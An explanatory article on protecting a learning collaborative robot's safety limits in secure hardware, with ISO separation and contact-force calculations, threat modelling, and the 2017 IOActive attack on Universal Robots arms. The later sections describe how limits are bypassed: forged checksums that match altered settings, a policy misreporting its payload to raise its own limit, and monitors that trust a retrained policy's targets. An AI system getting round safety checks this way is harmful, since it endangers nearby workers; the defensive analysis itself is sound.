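# Keeping a learning robot's safety limits fixed in secure hardware

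## Learning robots, safety limits and secure hardware

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial arm that shares its workspace with people instead of standing in a cage. To keep people safe, it must stay within safety limits, which are numerical bounds such as a top speed, a minimum distance, a maximum contact force or the boundary of a forbidden region. Engineers choose these limits before the robot starts work, but a robot that keeps learning changes its behaviour afterwards. One response is to hold the limits in protected hardware that the learning software cannot rewrite, and to check every motion command there before it reaches the motors.

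Suppose a robot arm at an assembly bench hands brackets to a worker and records its handovers all day. Overnight, its software retrains on the recordings to increase the number of handovers per hour. The next morning, the gripper reaches the worker's palm in half the time, though nobody has changed a safety setting. What stops the new version from moving too fast near the worker's hand?

The part that changed overnight is the learned policy, the trained software that turns sensor readings into proposed motions. The scene is invented, but its elements are real. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an arm on 1,000 handovers between people to pass objects to someone who was moving. In their user studies, this cut handover time compared with a robot that assumed a stationary receiver. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026)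 used between 15 minutes and five hours of real-robot data to make the hardest phase of some tasks about three times faster. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration by an expert human operator. These were insertion and fastening tasks that didn't involve handing objects to a person.

Robots are also starting to be retrained during use outside the laboratory. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their recordings, and the whole fleet received the updated policy. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a similar loop with 16 two-armed robots. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) covers a company whose robots learn from workers' demonstrations and on-the-spot corrections.

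Discounting later rewards can push a learning robot to work faster. Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a human supervisor marked an attempt as a success and 0 otherwise, and they discounted later rewards by a factor γ below 1 per step. A success at step T is therefore worth γ^T. If γ is 0.99, for example, finishing in 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and finishing in 50 is worth about 0.61. The calculation has no term for people. Training did include a penalty for departing from the original policy, which grows with the square of the difference between the new action and the old one. But a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a penalty, and Xu and colleagues observed that the policy learned to depart from the original wherever doing so raised the predicted value. Such a penalty can't serve as a safety limit, which has to hold even when breaking it would increase the reward.

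### From a proposed motion to a motor torque

*Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues) divides an industrial robot's controller into two parts. The high-level controller, usually a PC-type computer with a real-time operating system, calculates each joint's target position at each instant. The low-level controller, built on a microcontroller, measures the joints' actual positions and continually adjusts the motor torques to keep the joints on target. In a learning robot, the policy supplies all or a large part of the targets, whereas a conventional robot's high-level controller follows a program that someone wrote.

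Suppose the policy proposes a movement towards the worker's palm. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), which used a research arm made by Franka, the policy issued 50 actions a second. Software turned each one into target joint angles, q_des, and an inner loop running 1,000 times a second computed the torques τ:

τ = K_p (q_des − q) − K_d q̇ + τ_ff

Here q and q̇ are the measured joint angles and velocities. K_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls each joint to its target, K_d damps the motion, and τ_ff is an additional feedforward torque. The equation contains no speed limit, so the inner loop drives the joints towards each target however fast they would have to move to reach it. The policy sets the speed indirectly, through the spacing of its targets. At 50 targets a second, a spacing of 5 millimetres moves the gripper at roughly 250 millimetres per second, and a spacing of 20 millimetres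 commands a metre per second.

Research set-ups do put limits along this chain, at several places:

- At the policy's output. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a policy and a low-level controller on two separate computers, with every rotation command clipped to 0.25 radians. Large rotation commands could cause controller errors.
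- Inside the motion controller. In *A comparison of visual representations for real-world reinforcement learning* (2025), which used a UR5e cobot, the controller capped the gap between the measured and the target pose at a value Δ. Since the spring part of the force is stiffness times gap, it could never exceed k_p Δ, which softened contact.
- In the driver, just above the motors. *Tune to Learn* clamped the torques and their rate of change. *Biconvex Optimization for Smooth Minimum-Time Trajectories around Convex Obstacles* (2026), where a planner and not a learned policy chose the path, had caps on joint velocity and acceleration, plus a timer that set the commanded velocity to zero if commands stopped arriving for 10 milliseconds.

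These limits mostly protect the arm and the experiment. None of them depends on where a person's hand is. They are set in ordinary software, so anyone who can edit the controller or the driver can also edit the limits.

A cobot approved for work near people needs something sturdier, normally a safety controller, which is a separate and usually duplicated processor certified for functions such as speed monitoring. It compares the arm's measured motion with the limits and triggers a protective stop when the arm breaks one. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) includes a requirement for almost exactly the situation in the bench scene. When the operator and the robot use the shared hand-over area at the same time, the robot must make a safety-rated monitored stop and resume work afterwards. Under that rule, the overnight speed-up makes no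 difference near the hand, because the arm is stopped.

The answer to the worker's question is therefore the safety controller, provided that its settings are correct and stay correct. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the hidden risks of industrial automation programming* likewise says that if safety systems are correctly configured, an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements but could still cause small unintended movements and interrupt production.

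The separation between learning software and safety settings may also become harder to see from outside. *Cobots Growing More Collaborative, Gaining Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Universal Robots, a cobot manufacturer, is putting AI in the control box, the handheld teach pendant and the tool flange. The company is also building security features into the same generation of products, according to *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* (Mattalian, 2026). When learning software and safety settings share a cabinet, safety depends more on how well they are isolated from each other inside it.

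### Learning, intrusion and inconvenience

Learning can cause unwanted changes without anyone intending harm. It usually leaves the limit unchanged but changes how often the robot reaches it. After retraining, a policy that used to stay well below the top speed may run at it all day. Learning can also produce movements that nobody demonstrated. The robots of Xu and colleagues, for example, began to wiggle a connector while pushing it in. *VOLT* (2026), on training robots to move faster than their demonstrations, reports that speeding up every action uniformly led to more failures, particularly where the task needed precise motion. Those were task failures, not injuries, but placing a bracket in a person's moving hand also requires precision. The problem is worse if the limit is stored where the training software can overwrite it, such as in a settings file that the nightly run regenerates.

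Longari and colleagues consider outsiders who reach a robot through an exposed industrial router, and insiders who plug a malicious USB drive into the controller. Either kind of intruder might deliberately raise a safety limit, disable the program that applies it, or send commands that bypass it.

Legitimate users who find the limits a nuisance may well be the most common of the three sources. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. About half knew of a case where a superior was aware of it, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff do it. These are volunteers' estimates about machines in general, not cobots, so the exact percentages deserve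 little weight. The difference between types of safeguard is more useful. Respondents reported frequent or permanent defeating far more often for movable guards (45.4%) than for devices such as light barriers (14.9%), which DGUV attributes to such devices getting less in the way.

A speed limit on a cobot deliberately slows the work. KAN (2012), a German body concerned with safety standards, identified constraints on the pace of work as a continual incentive to disable protective devices. The production manager, who has just watched the arm get twice as fast and then stop at the hand-over area, has that incentive and probably also has the password needed to change the limit.

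### Safety and security

In engineering, safety means protection against faults and accidents, while security means protection against deliberate interference. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *From bits to atoms* and point out that one event can involve both. If someone dazzles a robot's laser scanner and causes a collision, the dazzling is an attack and the collision is an accident of the kind safety engineers worry about. An unlucky reflection could cause the same collision without an attacker.

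A robot can be safe in this sense without being secure. Suppose a safety controller has two processors, each of which measures the arm's speed and compares it with a stored limit of 250 millimetres per second. If one processor fails, their results differ and the arm stops, which is good protection against a random fault. But if an intruder changes the limit to 2,500 in both memories, the results still match, and the arm can move at ten times the intended limit without being stopped.

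A machine can also be secure but unsafe. In 1979, a one-ton transfer vehicle in a Ford factory in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand while the machine was still active. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts this case and two later ones. No one had interfered with the machine, so even perfect protection against intruders would not have made Williams safer.

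A user who bypasses a safety measure because it is inconvenient fits neither definition neatly. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power, and the robot's arm killed him. He bypassed the fence deliberately but did not intend any harm. Designers who plan only for broken parts and hostile outsiders will overlook people like him.

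### What an enclave does, and why nobody careful says "tamper-proof"

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor whose code and data other software on the same chip cannot read or alter. Longari and colleagues used a widespread version, Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world". The hardware enforces the division, so even the normal world's operating system cannot access what belongs to the secure world. On a cobot, the learned policy would run in the normal world, and the limits and the check would sit in the secure world. The policy could submit a command to the check but could not change the limits the check uses. An enclave is primarily a security measure that keeps other software out. Unlike a safety controller with duplicated processors, it does not by itself detect failures in its own circuitry.

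The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes such hardware in more modest terms than the "tamper-proof" sometimes used in sales language. Its *quadrant* entry, on technology for guarding cryptographic equipment, uses "tamper-resistant protection", and its *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry, on devices that guard digital keys, uses "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant". Tamper-resistant means that an attacker cannot readily get in, and tamper-evident means that a break-in leaves signs. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) mentions a robot-sized example of tamper-evident protection, a mesh of fine conductive traces that break when someone cuts through it. Evidence of a break-in is very useful for a secret key, because the owner can then cancel the key, but it helps protect a worker's hand only if the broken mesh also stops the robot's arm.

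In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn described attacks on smartcards and other security processors and concluded that trusting tamper resistance "is problematic". Ross Anderson's later textbook chapter, *Tamper Resistance*, is more favorable to the best devices. He and his students spent years attacking the IBM 4758, a processor that banks used to guard PINs, which was wrapped in a membrane of overlapping conductive zigzags. They never found a way through its hardware, but they did find a sequence of permitted commands that made the banking software on it leak PINs and keys. A robot's enclave could fail in the same way, even with the chip intact, if its "set new limit" command accepted instructions from the wrong program.

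### The number, the program and the path

"The limit is in secure hardware" can therefore mean different things, so it helps to ask separately about the stored number, the program that applies it, and the path from that program to the motors.

Protecting the number means that nobody without authority can change 250 to 2,500. If that protection fails, even a flawless program will enforce the wrong limit. Protecting the program means that nobody can tamper with the comparison or the code that decodes the sensor readings. An attacker who leaves the 250 alone could still replace the comparison with a line that always returns "accept", or make the program read half the arm's true speed. Protecting the path means that every command must pass the check before it reaches the motors, and that nothing alters it afterwards. Feng and colleagues give an example of a path failure in which an unauthorised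 program joins the robot's internal message network and publishes a false speed command. That command bypasses the check, even though the number and the program might both be intact.

Enclave hardware can help protect the path to the motors as well as the stored limits. A microcontroller addresses its attached devices as if they were memory, so a designer can assign the motor interface to the secure world and prevent ordinary software from writing to it directly. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) describes protected checks on motor commands, tested on systems that included a small drone and a robot arm. In the drone test, an attack corrupted the stored control settings and sent wrong pulses to one motor. The check caught it because it examined both the settings and the resulting pulses. The test simulated an intruder and did not involve a learned policy.

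That difference matters when such a system is reused for a robot that learns. Longari and colleagues put an attack detector inside TrustZone, where compromised control software could not alter it. The detector estimates how much torque the motors should produce to follow the high-level controller's targets, and raises an alarm when the actual torque differs too much from the estimate. The design treats those targets as trustworthy. If the policy sets faster targets after retraining and the motors follow them, the torque still matches the estimate and the detector raises no alarm. It compares the motion with the policy's targets, but protecting the worker at the bench requires comparing it with a fixed limit.

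## Setting the speed, distance and force limits

A fixed limit must be justified, and engineers have two established ways of calculating one for an arm beside a person. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away to stop before anyone can reach it, so a faster arm needs more distance. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the arm slow enough that a collision should not hurt. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a maximum robot speed from each method. A speed limit is convenient because a check on motion commands can easily compare a speed with a stored maximum.

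### What the 2025 standard changed

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out both methods in 2016 in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, a supplement to the robot safety standard ISO 10218. In February 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 and moved most of the specification into them. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build robot arms into working installations. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and traces where each provision went.

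| Subject | ISO/TS 15066:2016 | ISO 10218-2:2025 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | 5.5.4 | 5.14.5 | Binding |
| Formula for the separation distance | 5.5.4 | Annex L | Binding |
| Power and force limiting | 5.5.5 | 5.14.6 | Binding |
| Force and pressure limits for the body | Annex A | Annex M | Guidance |

Annex N gives guidance on measuring contact forces. The matching requirements for the arm are in clauses 5.10.3 and 5.10.4 of Part 1, which also lists new safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance (ISO, 2025). The body limits in Annex M are only guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that clause 5.14.6 refers to the annex, so an integrator can hardly set a contact limit without it.

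The 2011 edition named the collaborative methods but gave almost no detail on how to carry them out. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative, and defines an application as the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. A safe speed therefore depends on the whole application, so it can't be set for the arm alone. This definition is awkward for a learning robot because the learned policy serves as the task program, and retraining can replace that policy overnight.

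Part 2 also adds clause 5.5.5, which covers the settings of safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues list checksums, verification of the configuration and protection against unauthorised change among its requirements. A secure enclave is one possible way to provide that protection. Part 1 adds two classes of robot. Class I arms weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 mm/s; all others are Class II. Safety functions must reach performance level b on a Class I robot and level d on a Class II robot. Level d is the second-highest of five grades for how rarely a function fails dangerously. An arm that hands over brackets at a useful speed will almost certainly be in Class II.

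### How much distance the arm needs

The separation formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap between a person and the robot before the robot has stopped:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms as follows.

- S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and brakes. It equals v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.
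- S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, v_r T_r.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance. At constant deceleration it is half of v_r T_s.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The intrusion distance depends on the sensor's resolution. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses C = 8(d − 14), in millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects therefore adds 128 mm.

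Suppose the worker walks towards the bench at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop, and intrusion and measurement errors together come to 0.3 m. The worker covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m while reacting and 0.15 m while braking. With the 0.3 m for errors, the total is 1.19 m.

If the retrained policy doubles the arm's speed to 2.0 m/s and the brakes stay the same, stopping takes 0.6 seconds. The worker covers 1.12 m, the arm covers 0.20 m before braking and 0.60 m while braking, and the total rises to 2.22 m. Nearly half of the extra metre comes from the worker, who has 0.3 seconds longer to walk. A stored distance is valid only with a stored top speed, because an installation that still triggers a stop at 1.19 m will let the gap close before the arm is at rest, even though nobody has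 changed the distance.

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place light curtains, scanners and similar devices. ISO revised it in November 2024 and the figure survived. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for the upper limbs. If the faster figure yields a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the slower one, provided that the result does not go below 500 mm. Both totals above are well over that, so 1.6 m/s is the right value for them. (The 2025 robot standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, but the two speeds are the same there.)

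The formula doesn't cover the worst case, though. ISO (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard's scope, along with anyone under 14. A worker who trips towards the arm can reach it sooner than the formula allows for.

Designers also assume lower speeds for people when they think the layout justifies it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s for a UR5 arm because its workspace was small. With the paper's other values, the formula gives a distance of about 0.35 m, instead of about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s. The arm and the sensor are the same in both cases, so the 18 cm difference comes entirely from an assumption about how people move in that room.

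Reaction times vary at least as much. Standard Bots' manual for its Core robot arm gives a worst-case response time of 600 milliseconds to an external safety signal. In that time, a person walking at the standard speed covers 0.96 m. The arm's own movement and any margin add to that distance.

### From a distance to a speed

A check that knows where the worker is needs the formula the other way round: at this distance, how fast may the arm go? Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the rearranged version. With d for the present distance, a for the braking deceleration and C for all the margins together, it reads:

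v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a T_r − v_h

For the arm in the example, a is 3.33 m/s². The formula returns 1.0 m/s at 1.19 m, as it should, and 0.52 m/s at 0.80 m. It reaches zero at 0.46 m, because the worker covers 0.16 m during the reaction time and the margins take up the other 0.30 m.

Many installations use a simpler rule than the formula. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone is in the inner field and runs at full speed when both fields are clear. In between, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. A straight line is a safe substitute for the formula if its two ends lie on the formula's curve, because the curve bulges upwards between them and the line therefore never allows a higher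 speed. At 0.80 m, a line from 0.46 m to 1.19 m allows 0.47 m/s where the formula allows 0.52 m/s. This method seems to suit a small protected program because it requires storing only two distances and a top speed, avoids computing a square root, and slows the arm only modestly.

The larger loss comes from the method itself. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds against recorded human movements. A controller that applied the classical formula averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps, while another controller finished 994. The second controller used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during a stop. It could also swerve off its path instead of waiting, which produced large deviations from the planned route. Much of the gain therefore came from being able to leave the path, and the prediction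 depends on the accuracy of the acceleration estimate. Still, the difference in laps shows why a plant would want to move away from the simple formula, and why the people running it might be tempted to reduce the safety margins.

Separation monitoring can't cover the whole bracket handover, because a moving arm can't put a part into a worker's palm while staying 0.46 m away from it. Either the arm stands still and the worker reaches for the bracket, or the last part of the movement has to rely on contact limits.

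### How fast a touch may be

The contact formula follows from a simple collision model that Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) work through in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot moving at speed v hits a body part that is at rest. Their effective masses, meaning the share of each one's mass that takes part in the collision, are m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

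The spring is at its tightest when both masses are moving at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at m_R v/(m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that instant from the energy before impact leaves ½μv² in the spring, where μ is the combined mass:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

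v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Other researchers have criticised this assumption as unrealistic. Zanella and colleagues show that it is unnecessary, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound.

For a brief blow to the chest, the specification allows 280 N and assumes a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. Against a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg and the speed limit is about 0.54 m/s. For the hand, the specification allows the same force but assumes a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so μ is about 0.58 kg and the limit is about 1.35 m/s. The limit is higher for the hand, even though it is three times as stiff as the chest, because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside.

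A hand resting on a bench cannot move away if the gripper comes down on it, so it behaves like an immovable object and μ becomes the full 15 kg of the robot. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating such cases this way and using the lower force limit for sustained contact, which is 140 N for the hand. The permitted speed then drops to 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the value for a free hand.

ISO/TS 15066 accounts for clamping only by lowering the force limit, not by changing the masses. On that reading, the formula keeps the free hand's mass of 0.6 kg and gives a speed limit of 0.67 m/s, five times the limit for an immovable hand. The paper *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) sets out four interpretations of a fast contact with a trapped body part. The choice of interpretation matters even at a familiar speed such as 250 mm/s. At that speed, the 15 kg robot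 would exert about 265 N on an immovable hand, which is just under the limit for a brief blow but almost double the limit for sustained pressure.

Manufacturers' presets aren't sufficient on their own either. Standard Bots limits the tool tip to 0.75 m/s by default and describes this as safe for most collaborative settings, but by the chest formula that speed is acceptable only if the robot's effective mass is below about 6.5 kg. In its manual, the company does tell users to carry out a full safety assessment first and suggests a stricter preset where the payload or tool calls for more caution.

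The two methods also work together. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises force limiting on its own for slowing the robot even when nobody is near, and describes earlier work that switches between the methods according to distance. In the running example, the separation formula allows more than 0.54 m/s when the worker is more than about 0.82 m away. At shorter distances, the chest limit would let the arm move faster than the separation formula does, provided the arm cannot trap a hand or hit a more sensitive part of the body.

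### Where the force limits come from

The limits are based mainly on a study at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, the researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from the German Social Accident Insurance added reference measurements and criteria for a low risk of minor injury. None of this work involved impacts. To cover them, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the slow-pressing limit for contacts shorter than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. The 280 N limit for the chest and the hand is double their slow-pressing limit of 140 N.

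According to the specification, the data are limited and may need revising, but ISO carried the limits unchanged into the 2025 standard. Zanella and colleagues cite newer experiments that measured thresholds in real impacts, separated the onset of pain from the most pain a person will tolerate, and examined how a small contact area changes what people feel. They consider such thresholds better suited to moving robots than those in the old table.

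*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the limits as values at which injury is not expected, though they derive from sensitivity to pain. The usual defence is that pain starts well before damage, so a limit on pain is a cautious limit on injury. That seems reasonable for the 100 healthy adults in the study, but their results are weak evidence about a worker with an inflamed wrist. The assumption is also hard to confirm directly, because data on mild injury come mostly from cadavers, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents.

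The sharper dispute concerns the robot's side of the formula. ISO/TS 15066 takes the effective mass of the robot to be half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

*How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* calls this model simplified and inaccurate. *A General Safety Framework* adds that the model lets contact forces exceed the thresholds for heavy robots and is suitable only for blunt shapes. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the model often slowed robots needlessly but missed hazards in certain poses.

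These findings are compatible, because the true effective mass depends on how the arm is folded and which way it is moving. For a contact in direction u it is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where M now stands for the matrix describing the arm's inertia at its joints, and J converts joint motion into motion at the point of contact. Both change with the pose. If m_u is below the ISO figure, the robot is slower than it has to be, and if it is above, the speed limit is too high. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) chose 0.5 m/s for its collision tests precisely because the calculated force at that speed exceeded 280 N in some poses and stayed below it in others.

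For someone choosing a speed limit, whether a hand can be trapped probably matters more than the uncertainty about pain thresholds. Trapping changes the permitted speed by a factor of ten. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so if the true pain threshold is 20% lower, the speed should be 20% lower.

### How long each number lasts

Before an engineer puts these numbers in protected memory, it helps to know which of them will ever need to change.

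| How long it holds | In the distance formula | In the contact formula |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's life | Walking speed; the safety controller's share of the reaction time; error in the robot's measured position | Mass of the arm's moving parts; force limit, stiffness and mass for each part of the body |
| One installation | Intrusion distance; error in the person's measured position; the sensor's share of the reaction time | Which parts of the body the arm can reach, and where it could trap them |
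| One tool or payload | Stopping time; braking distance | Payload; shape and contact area of the tool and workpiece |

Walking speed and the body values describe people and change only when ISO revises them, so they suit permanent storage well. The arm's own properties are less permanent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, wear, surface condition and dirt on the sensors among the things that shift reaction time, braking and measurement error in service. In its worked case, the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and the uncertainty allowance rises by 0.10 m. Together, these changes increase the required separation by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m, and the weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. The person is 2.0 m away, so the robot is 0.86 m too close, but a check against a limit stored at commissioning would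 not reveal this. For stored braking values to last for years, the designer has to base them on an aged, hot, fully loaded arm.

The braking figures must also depend on the arm and not on the learned policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a robot that must keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. Its separation distance can only be bounded using the worst stopping time measured, and a new policy may require new braking figures. A bench-mounted arm avoids this problem if its safety controller and brakes can stop it without any help from the learned software.

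The limits set at installation hold only until somebody moves the bench or changes the scanner, and learning can also invalidate them. Suppose the integrator saw that the arm always approached the worker's palm from above, over open space, and set the speed limit for a hand that was free to move. After retraining, the arm comes in low from the side and passes a steel fixture, where it could trap the worker's fingers. The room and the limit haven't changed, but the limit depended on the old policy's usual route. An integrator can rely on a route only if a forbidden region, enforced outside the policy, keeps the arm on it. Otherwise, the integrator has to set the limit for the most dangerous route the arm can physically take.

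Tools and payloads change the most often, sometimes several times a minute. Under the ISO rule, an arm with 24 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 12 kg with an empty gripper, 15 kg with a 3 kg bracket (as in the earlier example) and 20 kg with an 8 kg casting. The corresponding speed limits for contact with the chest are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.48 m/s. If the protected table holds only the limits for the empty gripper, the arm can hit a chest with about 336 N while carrying the casting, a fifth over the force limit. The same mistake produces 181 N on a trapped hand, where 140 N is allowed.

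Payload also affects the distance formula. If the casting reduces the arm's braking deceleration by a quarter, the 1.19 m from the first example becomes 1.40 m. The payload's shape can matter more than its weight, because each part of the human body has a pressure limit as well as a force limit, and force is pressure times area. Where the pressure limit is the stricter of the two, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed. A light bracket with a thin edge may therefore need a lower speed limit than a heavy block with rounded corners.

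An integrator who freezes a single set of limits must base it on either the worst case or a typical case, and both have drawbacks. Worst-case limits keep people safe, but the arm then moves its empty gripper at 0.48 m/s when 0.58 m/s would be safe, and if one part in the catalogue has a sharp edge, the arm must carry every other part at the speed set for that one. This kind of nuisance leads people to defeat safeguards. Typical-case limits let the arm move too fast whenever the load is heavier or sharper than typical.

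The practical alternative is to protect a table with one row for each approved combination of tool and payload, and to use the slowest row whenever the combination is unknown. The rows can stay fixed as long as the installation doesn't change, but the choice of row changes from minute to minute. That choice needs as much protection as the numbers, because a wrongly declared payload selects the wrong limit even when the table is intact. If the learned policy reports what the gripper is holding, it can raise its own speed limit without altering any stored value.

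## Listing the ways a limit can be changed or bypassed

A policy can bypass a protected limit by misreporting its payload, among other ways. An engineer needs to list these ways for each robot cell before choosing hardware, because an enclave that blocks one may leave the rest open. Security engineers call this threat modelling. Under Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, part of the manual for the company's current cobot software, the integrator must identify threats, divide the installation into trust zones and specify what each component needs. Safety engineering has a similar rule in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. *Small Wonder* (2021), a Black Hat talk on robot security, quotes the clause, which calls for a security analysis wherever deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable.

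### Writing the list for one cell

Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* gives a six-step method for cobots and applies it to a welding cell. The engineer draws the cell, states what has to stay true of it, and lists the people, the things worth protecting and the ways into the system. The engineer then identifies the threats, chooses a defence for each, and checks that the defences have not created new threats. In the paper's example, a camera that recognises authorised users is itself a new way into the system. An enclave has the same drawback because it needs some route for loading new limits, and that route should also be listed as a way in.

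A fixed limit requires that the arm never exceed the limits that an authorised person approved for this tool, payload and layout. Each row of the list names who or what could act, through which interface, and on which target (the stored number, the checking program or the path to the motors). The bracket bench has at least six interfaces: the network socket, the pendant, the USB port, the scanner that locates the worker, the tool changer and the overnight training run. Eight kinds of people, six interfaces and three targets give 144 combinations, most of which make no sense, so it is quicker to take one interface at a time and ask who can reach it on an ordinary working day.

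Karachristou and Clark use STRIDE, a checklist from 1999 whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Tampering is the most obvious threat to a safety limit, but others matter too. Spoofing includes sending a false scanner signal that the floor is empty. Repudiation means denying having done something, which becomes a practical problem when a technician finds a limit set to 2,500 instead of 250 and no log shows who typed it. An attacker can also cause denial of service by repeatedly triggering protective stops. This hurts nobody directly, but repeated false stops give the production manager a strong reason to switch the safeguard off.

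Karachristou and Clark consider current employees the hardest attackers to plan for, because they have physical access and understand the system. Their list of threats also includes a user who misconfigures the robot by accident.

### The 2017 attack on a cobot's safety settings

The security firm IOActive (2017) published an attack on Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. Its researchers combined six flaws to change the safety limits over the network and disable the emergency inputs and the virtual planes that bound the workspace. They could then move the arm as they liked. IOActive developed the attack on the manufacturer's simulator, using the real control program. It also released a video of an arm swinging wildly.

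IOActive's researchers also defeated the checksum, a short code calculated from a larger set of data. *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022) describes how a UR3 calculates a checksum from its safety settings and displays it so that an operator can see whether anything has changed. Integrators often write the value on the robot itself. IOActive's researchers expected this and made their altered settings produce the original checksum, so anyone comparing the screen with the note would have found a match.

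Someone can change a safety limit without changing the checksum. Suppose the checksum is the sum of all the settings. Raising the speed limit from 250 to 2,500 adds 2,250 to the sum, and lowering an unused setting by 2,250 cancels the change. Real checksums use more elaborate arithmetic and are good at catching accidents. Random damage to the data leaves a 16-bit checksum unchanged only about once in 65,536 cases. But a person who knows the formula can choose changes that leave the checksum the same, so a matching checksum is good evidence that the memory has not decayed but poor evidence that an authorised person chose the settings. Showing who chose them requires a code that depends on a secret, as a digital signature does. A plain checksum therefore can't provide the protection against unauthorised change that ISO 10218-2 also requires.

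A second safety processor does not help if both processors load the altered settings. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 3.4.x.x* lists separate "Safety A" and "Safety B" firmware, which suggests that the arms it covers had two safety processors.

### What the manufacturer has changed since

Universal Robots told Fortune (2017) that it monitored potential vulnerabilities and that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification". Certification was a weak answer because the robot safety standards of the time did not explicitly address attacks. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported that Rethink Robotics, whose cobots IOActive had also examined, fixed its flaws in February 2017, while Universal Robots had not fixed its own by August. The Universal Robots release note for the second release after the version IOActive called unpatched has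 an entry that reads only "Security fixes".

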